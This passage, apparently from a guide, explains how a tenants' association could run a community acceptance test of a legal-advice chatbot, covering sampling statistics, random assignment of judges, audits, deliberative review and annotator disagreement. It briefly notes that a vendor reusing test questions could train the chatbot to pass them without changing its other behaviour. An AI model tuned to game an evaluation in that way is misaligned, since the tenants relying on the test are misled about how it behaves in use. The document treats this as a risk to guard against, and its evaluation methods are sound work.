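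The drawback is that a stratified set no longer resembles real use. Suppose 20 of 60 test questions involve signing, and the chatbot gets a fifth of those wrong and everything else right. Its violation rate in the test is 6.7 per cent. If only 5 per cent of real questions involve signing, its rate in use is 1 per cent. The association can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of real questions:

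rate in use = Σ (group's share of real questions × violation rate in that group)

A simpler solution is to keep two sets. The random sample tests whether the chatbot meets the overall limit, and the stratified set shows the tenants where it fails and which uses to restrict.

The stratified set should also include questions where two norms conflict. Suppose another norm is that the chatbot shouldn't talk down to tenants. A woman writes that she has found a new flat, has thought over the landlord's offer and only wants help with the form. Under Norm 7, the chatbot should send her to the clinic first, but she may find that patronising. Members should write down before the test which norm they want to prevail. If they can't agree, they should leave the answer out of the violation count, because they haven't told the chatbot what to do.

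### Asking the same question again

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Broadwater sent models identical prompts 100 times and found failures in about 5.5 per cent of answers even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness, and in 7.6 per cent at temperature 1.0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether models refuse harmful requests and found that a single answer was misleading for 7.6 per cent of prompts. It recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

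For the random sample, one answer per question is enough, because the chatbot's inconsistency averages out over many questions. Repeated answers are more useful for questions where a single failure would do serious damage. If the chatbot recommends signing tonight one time in ten, the panel has a 10 per cent chance of seeing that advice in a single answer and a 65 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in ten answers.

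Repeats can't replace new questions, though. Three answers to each of 60 questions make 180 outputs, but if the chatbot usually fails a question either every time or never, the panel learns little more from them than from one answer to each question.

### Hiding the source and allowing "can't decide"

To find out whether the norms made any difference, the panel also needs to judge the baseline model's answers to the same questions. The organisers should hide the source by mixing the two models' answers in random order and giving them the same formatting. Mentions of the norms might still reveal which answers came from the tuned model, so the organisers can ask members at the end to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess much better than chance, the association should treat the comparison with suspicion.

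*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends paired statistical tests for comparisons like this. A common one counts only the questions on which one model passed and the other failed. Suppose the baseline alone broke a norm on 15 questions and the tuned model alone did so on 3. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

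Members should also be able to record a neutral judgment. Mushkani treats a high share of neutral judgments as a reason to review a system or narrow its use. But people may choose the neutral option because they are tired, so the Montréal team recorded response times to help interpret these judgments. When members compare two answers, the form should have separate options for "both are fine", "both break a norm" and "I can't tell", which the Montréal totals don't distinguish.

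The pass rule also has to cover undecided answers. Suppose the limit is four violations, and the panel finds three violations and six answers it can't decide on. The chatbot passes if the six count as acceptable and fails if they count as violations. As with members who drop out, the organisers could work out the result both ways and, if the two results differ, ask more members to judge those six.

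### How many violations to allow

Factories have long faced a similar problem when they buy parts by the thousand and can't inspect them all. In acceptance sampling, the buyer inspects n parts chosen at random and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. The tenants can do the same with answers. If the chatbot breaks a norm in a share p of all its answers, NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, gives the chance that it passes as

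P(pass) = Σ [n! ÷ (d!(n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

Each term is the probability of finding exactly d violations, so the sum covers every result that leads to a pass. The formula assumes that the answers are randomly sampled and independent.

Suppose the tenants want to reject a chatbot that breaks a norm in 5 per cent of its answers but would accept one that does so in 1 per cent. They could judge 60 answers and allow no violations. With c = 0, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5 per cent chatbot passes with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the plan would usually reject it. But a 1 per cent chatbot passes with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or only about 55 per cent, so the tenants would reject an acceptable chatbot almost half the time.

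If the panel judges 181 answers and allows up to four violations, the bad chatbot still passes only about 5 per cent of the time, while the good one now passes about 96 per cent.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing: 60 answers, none allowed | Chance of passing: 181 answers, four allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% | 16% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | less than 0.1% |

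NIST calls the chance of rejecting something good enough the producer's risk and the chance of accepting something too bad the consumer's risk. If 1 per cent of the chatbot's answers are bad, the producer's risk is 45 per cent with a sample of 60 answers and 4 per cent with 181. A wrong rejection would hurt the tenants as well as the vendor, because they would lose a useful chatbot and may have to pay for another round of training that it didn't need.

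To design a plan, the tenants choose the two violation rates and the two risks they will accept, then have a computer find n, the number of answers to check, and c, the number of violations allowed. Keeping the consumer's risk at 5 per cent or less takes at least 59 answers with no violations allowed, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four. Four is the smallest limit at which a chatbot with a 1 per cent violation rate passes at least 95 per cent of the time.

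Allowing more failures without sampling more answers makes the test very lenient. NIST's example allows up to three defects in a sample of 52. Under that plan, a chatbot that broke the norms in 5 per cent of its answers would pass 74 per cent of the time.

The larger test is still manageable. If five members judge each of the 181 answers, the panel makes 905 judgments, or about 38 per member. At two minutes per judgment, each member spends about an hour and a quarter, or twice that if the panel also judges the baseline's answers.

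A chatbot can pass without following every norm. Four violations in 181 answers may be acceptable if they are spread across several norms, but worrying if all four involve norm 7. The stratified set helps only a little, because it has just five answers per norm. A chatbot that violated norm 7 in 45 per cent of relevant answers would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing no violations in those five. The association should set separate limits and judge far more answers for the few norms that matter most.

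A vendor may also ask to try again after failing. A chatbot with a 5 per cent violation rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the association reuses the same questions, the vendor can train the chatbot to answer those and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Every new attempt needs fresh questions, and the association should limit the number of attempts in advance.

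### Violations too serious to average out

If the panel finds no violations in n answers, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is easy to forget when a vendor presents perfect scores. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95 per cent of the time. Sixty clean answers therefore rule out rates above about 5 per cent, and Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934.

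A panel can't realistically read enough answers to rule out rare but grave failures. Suppose that once in 10,000 answers the chatbot tells a tenant to ignore a court summons, and the tenant loses the case by not turning up. To rule out that rate, the panel would need to read about 30,000 answers without finding this failure, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. An AI judge could read them instead, but the association would first have to check that it recognises the failure, and members would have hardly any examples to test it on.

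Kaur compares how much evidence a clean test and a single harmful answer provide for distinguishing a given harm rate from half that rate, using a test of 520 prompts. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, the clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the harmful answer. The harmful answer provides 1.7 times as much as the clean test at a rate of one in 1,000, and about 26 times as much at one in 10,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks once harm is rare enough, and look for other kinds of evidence.

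The tenants should therefore list the grave failures in advance and treat them separately from the violation limit. One confirmed case should block approval, whether it came from the random sample, a member's own question or a deliberate attempt to cause it. But finding no such case doesn't prove the chatbot is safe. The association can reduce the remaining risk by limiting what the chatbot does, for instance by having ordinary software send anyone who mentions a court date straight to the clinic. It can test that rule much more thoroughly than it can test a language model's judgment.

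### Why 2,100 judgments aren't 2,100 opinions

The pass rule accounts for luck in which answers the association draws, but not in who sits on the panel. For the 33.3 per cent of Montréal comparisons that the tuned model won, Mushkani gives a 95 per cent interval of 31.3 to 35.3 per cent, calculated as though all 2,100 comparisons were independent. But each of the 25 residents made about 84 of them, and one resident's choices aren't independent of each other, because someone who cares a lot about trees will keep choosing the picture with more trees.

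Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of judgments per person, and r measures how similar one person's judgments are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than judgments from different people) to 1 (all the same). If r is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 83 × 0.05 = 5.15. The 2,100 comparisons then carry as much information as about 408 independent ones (2,100 ÷ 5.15), and the margin of error on the 33.3 per cent grows from about 2 percentage points to about 4.6.

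The value of r is assumed, and the margin depends heavily on it. The margin would be 2.7 points with r at 0.01 and 8.5 points with r at 0.2. The main result still holds up fairly well. With r at 0.05, the tuned model's 70 per cent share of the comparisons in which residents expressed a preference has a margin of about 5 points, so it is still well above half.

The formula also limits the effective number the same people can contribute. With 25 people and r at 0.05, that limit is 25 ÷ 0.05 = 500, however many comparisons they make. Doubling each resident's comparisons to 168 would raise the effective number from 408 to only 449, while doubling the number of residents would raise it to 816. An association with money for extra hours should therefore spend it on more members instead of longer sessions.

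### Who judges which answers

When each member judges only some of the answers, whoever assigns them can influence the result even if every member judges honestly. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) names this practice after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one side. In the paper's example, Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. An organiser who gives Alice the health answer and Bob the political one will probably get two "unsafe" verdicts. Swapping the answers will probably produce none, although Alice and Bob each do the same amount of work.

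Liu and colleagues simulated this with two existing datasets in which people had judged many of the same items. A simulated organiser used each person's past judgments to predict how they would react to items, then selected a few of their judgments to push the results up or down. It had to keep everyone's workload and the number of judges per item the same, and in the chatbot data it also had to keep the demographic mix the same. The researchers then trained a model on the selected judgments and measured how it scored new items.

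The size of the effect varied widely. In one test, 104 people each judged three chatbot conversations for safety. The trained model flagged 15.6 per cent of new items as unsafe when the assignment ignored past judgments, and 72.4 per cent when the organiser steered the assignment to raise that share. In three other tests on chatbot data, steering added only 5 to 9 percentage points, and one of these results was compatible with no effect. In ratings of road hazards in videos, steering moved the average score up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

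The organiser could steer the outcome because they knew what each person was strict about. When the researchers shuffled each person's past reactions across the videos, the gap between upward and downward steering disappeared.

The tenants may not train anything on the panel's judgments, but steering could change a simple count even more directly. Suppose that 8 of the 24 members think an answer breaks norm 7 unless it explicitly tells the tenant not to sign, while the other 16 are satisfied if it mentions the clinic. Twelve of the 181 answers mention the clinic but don't tell the tenant not to sign, and nobody objects to any of the others. Five members judge each answer, and the majority decides. If the organiser assigns the eight strict members only to other answers, the panel finds no violations and the chatbot passes. If the organiser assigns three of them to each of the 12 answers, the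 panel finds 12 violations and the chatbot fails. In both cases, each member judges about 38 answers honestly. Random assignment would produce about two violations on average.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the organiser's ability to steer the results. When a rule that ignored past judgments set half of the assignments, the gap between upward and downward steering on the videos fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points. Requiring each person to judge a fixed number of items of each type also reduced the gap on the videos, but not clearly on the chatbot data. Giving every tenant the same mix of repair and eviction questions is therefore not enough to prevent steering.

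The association can go further and not let the organiser choose who judges which answer. It can publish the assignment rule before the test, have a computer assign the answers at random, and record who judged what. The draw can still give each answer the same mix of norm authors and fresh members. The vendor should have no part in the assignment. If a member has to drop an answer because it concerns her own landlord, another draw should pick her replacement.

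Random assignment prevents steering, but the result still depends partly on which members happen to judge which answers. In the chatbot experiments, models trained under different assignments, all made without regard to past judgments, disagreed on between 0.2 and 13 per cent of decisions. More judges per answer would reduce this. In the 60-answer test, every member could judge every answer in about two hours, so nobody would have to assign them. With 181 answers it would take six hours, so the association would probably have to divide the answers among members at random.

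## How do participatory audits and deliberative reviews work in practice?

Once the association has divided the answers fairly among its members, it has to decide what they do with them. Besides auditing the chatbot, members can hold a deliberative review, in which they discuss particular answers and give reasons before anyone records a verdict.

An audit can reveal failures nobody had thought of. For example, a tenant might discover that the chatbot gives the clinic's address in English but leaves it out in Spanish. A review rarely produces such surprises, because members see only the cases they are given. But members can decide whether an answer that gives the address and then recommends signing tonight breaks norm 7.

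An acceptance test may need both an audit and a deliberative review, with the audit first. The auditors' findings give the panel cases to discuss, and the vendor can fix the obvious faults before 24 people spend their evenings on the review. If the review came first, members would settle on an interpretation of the norms before seeing the answers that are hard to judge by it. After the last fix, the vendor should not change the chatbot until the panel has finished, because a verdict on one version is weak evidence about the next.

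### How an audit runs

Finding a pattern in a system's behaviour can take thousands of outputs, and few volunteers will label that many. *End-User Audits* (Lam et al., 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work. Participants used it to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. Each participant labels a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how they would label the rest, based on the labels of people who judged the program's training data similarly. The participant then explores the topics where their predicted labels and the program's scores differ most, and writes a report.

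Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention, such as the program's leniency towards veiled hate. Lam told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the aim was to see whether such people could make broad claims that would convince developers to act. Ojewale and colleagues conclude from the study that community members can lead an investigation if they get help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and communicating the results.

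The tenants can't copy the tool itself, because nobody has labelled thousands of chatbot answers by their 12 norms, but they can copy the help it gives auditors. A vendor can easily dismiss one report that the chatbot told someone to sign, but it's harder to dismiss a report that the chatbot recommended signing in answer to seven of ten questions that mentioned a deadline and none of ten that didn't. An auditor who finds a bad answer should therefore guess what triggered it, vary the question and record what happens.

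An audit can also run on little more than a worksheet. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, held a 90-minute session at an AI conference in 2025 with 16 queer participants in four groups. Each group examined one kind of system:

- a mental health chatbot for queer youth
- a free chatbot that targets adverts using what people confide in it
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images
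- the labelling of hateful material by low-paid workers to train such filters

After a short presentation, the groups spent 30 minutes listing possible harms, working out where in the system's development each could arise, and suggesting remedies. They took ten minutes to choose their main findings, and then everyone discussed them together.

The worksheet had four headings, taken from research on children's online safety. "Content" covers what a system produces, "conduct" how people behave with it, "contact" the people it connects users with or cuts them off from, and "contract" the terms users have to accept. Under content, the group with the mental health chatbot worried that its training transcripts might treat queer identities as an illness. Under contact, they worried that young people would choose an agreeable chatbot over professional help, though they accepted that it might be worth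 the risk for someone with no safe way to see a therapist. The tenants could use the headings to raise questions that reading the system's answers would not settle, such as what happens to people who rely on the telephone advice line (contact) and whether a landlord could ever obtain the conversations (contract).

All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and what data they had collected. This agreement is weak evidence, because every group used a worksheet that took them through those stages by name. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheet's structure may have led the groups to the same conclusion. The groups also discussed types of system instead of a real product, so they could identify what might go wrong but not whether it did. All the participants had a background in AI. The session shows that a community can organise an audit in an hour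 and a half, but the researchers ran no expert audit for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the community's audit found more than specialists would.

### What auditors miss

Researchers can identify what auditors overlook only if they know what there was to find. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) built their own search engine over a copy of Wikipedia and had 21 people audit it in three workshops of two and a half hours at the University of Glasgow. Participants first practised by auditing TikTok against a European rule that platforms must explain their recommendations. Then, before seeing any results from the new search engine, they each wrote down what mattered to them in search results. These notes became the standards for the audit.

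They spent the next hour marking and discussing printed screenshots of search results. For the query "famous doctor", the engine first ranked pages by matching words, then used a neural model that ranked them by meaning. On a standard measure of relevance, where 1 is perfect, word matching scored 0.09 and the neural model scored 1. Participants also preferred the neural model, but they noticed that the doctors in its results were mostly dead European men, which a relevance score doesn't measure.

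In the last search, participants looked up Tylenol, a brand of painkiller, and saw five results. The researchers had manipulated one of them, a biography of a woman called Helen Keaney, by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol", which raised it from 17th place into the top five. Although participants had been told to read all five snippets carefully, they accepted the list at first and became suspicious only after the facilitators had prompted them several times. One participant then pointed out that the snippet named Tylenol twice in the same list of brands.

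Rezk and colleagues think people had come to trust the neural model during the earlier searches. That is plausible, but everyone did the searches in the same order and there was only one planted result. Participants may also have been tired, or may have thought it reasonable for a search for Tylenol to find someone who had advertised it. Whatever the reason, people who knew they were auditing and had been told to read carefully missed something on the screen.

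The tenants should therefore not open their audit with a demonstration of the chatbot at its best. They should also plant some failures of their own. Suppose four groups of auditors read 48 conversations between them, and the organisers have planted failures in eight. If the auditors find six of the eight, they are catching about three-quarters of such failures. If they also find three real failures, the estimated number of real ones is

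3 × 8 ÷ 6 = 4

so they have probably missed about one. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and it assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones. Even so, it would stop the association from taking a short list of failures as proof that the chatbot has few. The organisers should tell everyone about the planted failures at the end, as the researchers in Glasgow did.

### Who designs the form?

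Community members should help write the audit form, because auditors tend to report what it has room for. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 teachers at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i what they would want from an auditing tool. In four one-hour workshops, the teachers looked at real AI outputs, including an arithmetic puzzle about picking pineapples and a simulated Captain Cook who presented his voyages as feats of navigation. Most found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in colonising the islands. The teachers then sketched tools that would trace an answer's sources, show whose perspective it reflected and whose it left out, or flag a problem for others to see.

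Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, so the teachers wanted to know who had taught the author, which a normal citation doesn't include. A form with boxes for "correct" and "incorrect" has no place for that question. The tenants similarly need to know who wrote a web page about settlements when the chatbot draws on it. Every sentence on the page may be accurate, but members will read it differently if a landlords' association wrote it.

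The teachers wanted the community to control the tools but disagreed about what that meant. Some favoured the state's office for Hawaiian education, some wanted no government involvement, and others preferred to leave it to each school. They also differed in which problems they could recognise. A few saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle, and some had never heard of the bamboo stamp that an AI-generated image had got wrong. Zhao and colleagues propose that less experienced members send doubtful outputs to more experienced ones and look up earlier reports, which would stay on computers the community controls. After the workshops, they dropped their plan to build a general-purpose tool. Their study offers only designs, so it can't show whether the proposed arrangement would catch more failures.

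In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues drew up a form for scoring AI outputs. They worked with practitioners of restorative justice, which brings people who have caused harm together with those they harmed so that they can repair the harm. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners, six of whom later met to check the researchers' interpretation and imagine uses for AI. The team used six principles to write 12 questions about an output. For instance, the principle "Violence creates more violence" led to a question about whether the answer avoids words such as "punishment" and "should".

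Wang and colleagues planned to have annotators choose the better of two answers, rate each answer from one to five on all 12 questions, and highlight the words that support each rating. They had not yet run this evaluation when they described it. They intended to recruit annotators who specialise in social justice and to use domain experts' ratings as the standard, so the practitioners who shaped the form might not fill it in.

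The highlighting is worth copying. If two tenants fail the same answer but highlight different sentences, they have found two faults, and the vendor knows where to look for each. Rating every answer on every norm is less attractive, because the tenants have 12 norms and each pair of answers would need 24 ratings. They would do better to mark only the norms an answer breaks.

The form should also distinguish between kinds of failure. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate records for wrong words, for right words with the wrong meaning, and for signs that people no longer trust the system. It gives the example of a phrase in Twi, a Ghanaian language, that can express praise but sounds like an insult when translated literally. Under the proposed procedure, if annotators disagree about a failure, evaluators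 from the community decide and write down why, so that an outside majority can't outvote them.

### Judging alone, then together

*Street review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025) shows how a deliberative review can run. The researchers studied how inclusive Montréal's streets seemed to different residents. They interviewed 28 people and sorted their descriptions of streets into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people in three focus groups then rated street images individually. Each group then discussed the same images with a facilitator and recorded a shared rating.

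Mushkani reports that in several cases, discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice something different in the image or change their earlier rating, so the group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones. Suppose three people give a street 4 out of 5 for accessibility because the pavement is wide. If a fourth points out that a wheelchair user couldn't get onto it, the group may settle on 2, even though their first ratings would probably average higher.

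Mushkani keeps both the individual ratings, which record how people react to an image by themselves, and the group's rating, which records what they are willing to defend after hearing one another's reasons. Both matter to the tenants. For norms about tone, the private reaction is probably the better evidence, because someone with the landlord at the door will read the chatbot's answer alone, with nobody to explain that it wasn't meant to sound patronising. Discussion is more useful for norm 7, where one member may know something about deadlines or evictions that the others don't.

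Street Review is weaker evidence that discussion improves judgments. Everyone in the focus groups who rated the images alone then discussed them, so some of the changes might have come from looking at the images again. With only three groups, a few persuasive people could also have had a large effect. And streets have no correct inclusivity score, so there is no way to check whether discussion moved the ratings closer to it.

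### When discussion helps and when it silences people

Discussion can help a group by spreading what one member has noticed, or harm it by making members copy one another. Suppose each of five panel members, working alone, would spot a certain violation seven times in ten. If they vote independently, the majority will catch it about 84 per cent of the time. If they talk first and everyone follows the first speaker, they will catch it only 70 per cent of the time, although their vote will now be unanimous. But if whoever spots the violation can point it out and convince the others, the group will miss it only when all five do, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. The value of the discussion depends on whether the person who noticed the problem speaks up and gets a hearing. (A persuasive member can spread a false alarm in the same way.)

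Mushkani points to Cicero, a system in which people work through difficult questions by structured argument, as a sign that deliberation can improve judgments. Groups can also lead people to conform. The best-known evidence of this comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. Each participant answered after several actors. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about a third of the time. They conformed much less often if they could write their answers down privately, or if even one of the actors gave the right answer.

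The actors in Asch's conformity experiments gave no reasons and were wrong on purpose, so a panel of tenants explaining their views to each other should do better. But Asch's participants could easily see which line was correct, so a panel member who is unsure whether an answer is patronising has more reason than they did to defer to a confident neighbour.

In a deliberative review, members should record a private judgment before anyone speaks and another after the discussion. The first gives everyone a position of their own to explain, and comparing the two lets the organisers see how many people changed their minds and in which direction.

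The facilitator should come from outside both the association and the vendor. But even an outsider can steer a group, as happened in the Glasgow workshops, where repeated prompting turned acceptance into suspicion. The facilitator should therefore ask what counts in favour of the answer and what counts against it in every case, and never hint at which cases deserve a closer look.

Members who still disagree should write down why, because they have less reason to give in late in a long meeting if they know their objections will be recorded. Mushkani's template for a disagreement log has space for the issue, at least two positions if members hold them, the evidence they cited, what they couldn't resolve and any decision they made.

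### A session plan for the tenants

The plan below combines these procedures. None of the studies above tried the whole sequence, so the association should rehearse it with a few members first. Four groups of three members carry out the audit. The 24 panel members then judge the 181 answers from the random sample and review the difficult cases.

| Session | Minutes | What members do |
|---|---|---|
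| Audit (3 hours) | 0–15 | Hear what the chatbot is for and read the 12 norms, without a demonstration |
| | 15–30 | Write down alone what they would worry about |
| | 30–80 | Question the chatbot alone and save any failures |
| | 80–90 | Break |
| | 90–130 | Try in groups to reproduce the failures by varying the questions |
| | 130–155 | Read 12 saved conversations per group, two of them with planted failures |
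| | 155–180 | Report the worst failures and learn which ones were planted |
| Private judging (2 hours) | 0–20 | Hear the briefing, read the lawyer's notes and answer a few factual questions |
| | 20–30 | Practise on answers that don't count |
| | 30–68 | Judge 19 answers alone |
| | 68–82 | Break |
| | 82–120 | Judge another 19 answers alone |
| Review (2½ hours) | 0–10 | Hear the rules for discussion |
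| | 10–70 | Review six cases in groups of six |
| | 70–80 | Break |
| | 80–120 | Review four more cases |
| | 120–150 | Check the written record and add any dissent |

The association should leave at least two weeks between the audit and the private judging so that a lawyer can check the facts in the reported failures and the vendor can make repairs. The organisers then collect the 181 answers from the repaired version. If the panel also judges the baseline model's answers, it will need a second session.

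In the review, each case takes ten minutes. Members spend two minutes reading the answer and judging it privately, five discussing it, one voting again in private, and two writing down their reasons. Two groups review every case separately, which allows for 20 cases in all. If both groups reach the same verdict, that verdict probably doesn't depend on one forceful speaker. If their combined vote is tied, the case counts as undecided.

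The cases should include any serious failures from the audit, answers the panel couldn't decide on, and answers on which the five judges split three to two, whether the majority found a pass or a violation. If the panel reviewed only violations, discussion could lower the number of violations but not raise it, which would give the vendor an incentive to ask for more discussion. If more than 20 cases qualify, the association should hold another session or choose among the close splits by lot.

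Members use the same form for private judging and for the review. They fill in the last three rows only after a discussion, and for answers that raise no problem they need only tick the verdict and say whether they would send it. For the answer about the $1,500 offer, a completed form might look like this:

| What the member records | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer number and chatbot version | 112, version 3 |
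| Verdict alone: violation, no violation or can't decide | No violation |
| Would you want the association to send this answer? | No |
| Norm in question | 7 |
| Words that decided it | The advice to sign tonight to avoid losing the money |
| Reason | It gives the clinic's address first, as the norm requires, but I wouldn't want my mother to follow the rest |
| Verdict after discussion | Violation |
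| What changed, if anything | Someone pointed out that the clinic doesn't open until Tuesday, so the tenant would sign before getting advice |
| Remaining disagreement | One member still thinks that giving the address is enough |

Auditors need a different form, with space for the exact question, the full answer, how often the failure recurred when they repeated the question, and what they think triggers it. The vendor should receive both sets of forms without names.

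At $20 an hour, the plan costs $2,160 for the panel and $720 for the auditors, plus the facilitators' fees. Before the first session, the association must decide whether the private vote before discussion or the vote after it counts towards the limit of four violations. The later vote is usually better informed, so it makes sense to use it for the cases under review and the private majority for all other answers. The association should publish the count both ways. If the chatbot fails on the private votes and passes only after discussion, members will want to read the reasons before they start using it.

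## What should happen when members disagree about the model?

Some answers will still split the panel after discussion. On answer 112, one member still thought the clinic's address was enough. The organisers need to know why members disagree before deciding what to do, because one dissenting member may have skimmed the answer while another read it closely and wants something different from the chatbot. Following the majority every time would treat both members the same.

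### Four reasons for a split verdict

Some disagreements come from carelessness. A member judging her thirty-eighth answer of the evening may miss that the last line recommends signing tonight. The organisers can estimate how often this happens by later slipping in a few answers that the same member has already judged. If members contradict themselves on 10 per cent of the repeats and one another on 30 per cent of answers, carelessness explains about a third of the disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this check. Nobody has settled how long to wait before the repeat, and members who remember their first verdict will look more careful than they are.

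In other cases, members want the same thing from an answer but disagree about a fact, such as whether the clinic opens before the landlord's deadline. Somebody can settle that by ringing the clinic. It is harder when nobody on the panel can look up the fact. If a tenant's message doesn't say whether she has somewhere else to live, a member who assumes she does will judge the answer differently from one who assumes she doesn't. Harvey and colleagues call such cases impossible, because the material contains too little information to decide them, and suggest reworking or removing them. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately, then adds context to the ambiguous cases and saves deliberation for those on which people disagree. That would suit the tenants, since adding two lines about the woman's circumstances takes much less effort than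 a ten-minute discussion among six people.

A vague norm can also split the panel. Norm 7 is "Tell tenants where to get free legal advice before they sign anything", and "before" can go with "tell" or with "get". The chatbot may only have to mention the clinic before the tenant signs, or it may have to do so early enough for the tenant to see a lawyer first. The remedy is to rewrite the norm, but the new wording may require less, as happened in an experiment by He and colleagues. They had one AI judge apply rules from Claude's constitution under twelve methods of legal interpretation, while another model reworded each rule to make the verdicts agree more. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" them. The disagreement score, which is 0 when all the verdicts match, fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

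Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a response that describes torture without criticizing it can satisfy the new rule while arguably breaking the old one. Rewording a rule can produce agreement because the new version requires less. The norm authors should therefore approve any new wording, and the panel should finish the current test under the old wording.

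The remaining disagreements are about values. Members may disagree, for example, about the woman who has decided to move to a new flat and only wants help with the form. Some would still send her to the clinic, because people under pressure often say they have made up their minds. Others think an adult who has decided to leave is entitled to help without a lecture. Both groups have read the answer properly, know the facts and understand the norm in the same way, so the association can only record the disagreement and decide how to proceed despite it.

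Members sometimes appear to disagree when they don't. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators what toxic Reddit comments implied, then had them explain their differences on 47 comments in English. All three had given the same answer for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers set aside mistakes and differing answers that were equally correct, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. For example, a comment about an earthquake in Turkey contained both the idea of harm coming to Muslim Turks and criticism of the president, and two annotators had each picked out one of these. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that the other annotators accepted as reasonable.

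These results probably make the annotators look better than they should, because they were classifying their own disagreements on comments where they already agreed about the basics. But the tenants should expect something similar when members fail the same answer for breaking different norms.

### What an agreement score can and can't tell the tenants

Researchers often sum up disagreement in a single number, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

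α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between judges and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts had been assigned at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of Meg and Owen, who each mark ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four, so Dₒ is 0.4. Between them they used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two of those twenty marks drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), so Dₑ is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095, which means that their agreement on six items out of ten is barely better than chance. A negative alpha would mean more disagreement than chance produces.

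Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it can be low when violations are rare, even if members agree on most answers. Suppose two members judge 100 answers and agree on 94 of them. If they both find violations in 47 and both pass 47, alpha is 0.88. If they both find violations in only 2 and both pass 92, alpha is 0.37, although they disagree on six answers in both cases. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason why alpha can be low for yes-or-no ratings on which people mostly agree. The tenant panel's alpha could therefore fall if the chatbot improves and produces fewer violations.

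Krippendorff once set 0.667 as the lowest acceptable alpha, and many researchers use it as a rule of thumb. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) shows that two visibly different sets of data can produce the same alpha. This makes a fixed cut-off hard to apply across tasks, so the tenants shouldn't fail a panel for scoring below 0.667.

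A low alpha also doesn't show which of the four causes produced the disagreement. A three-to-two split adds the same amount to Dₒ whether two members were tired or hold a different view of adulthood. Treating every low score as carelessness can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay for it, though the instructions or the material probably caused the disagreement.

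A high alpha can mislead too. If all five judges overlook that the clinic is closed until Tuesday, they will agree perfectly on the wrong verdict. The tenants can use alpha to see whether a norm needs attention, but they have to read members' written reasons to find out what kind of attention it needs.

### When the split follows a group

Disagreement matters more to an acceptance test when it is between groups of members. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which recurs with particular people or groups. Random variation tends to cancel out as more members judge each answer, but systematic variation remains, and the larger group consistently outvotes the smaller one.

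*ModelCitizens* measured such differences for toxic language. The researchers recruited 828 people in the US to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jews, Latinos and women. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5 per cent of posts.

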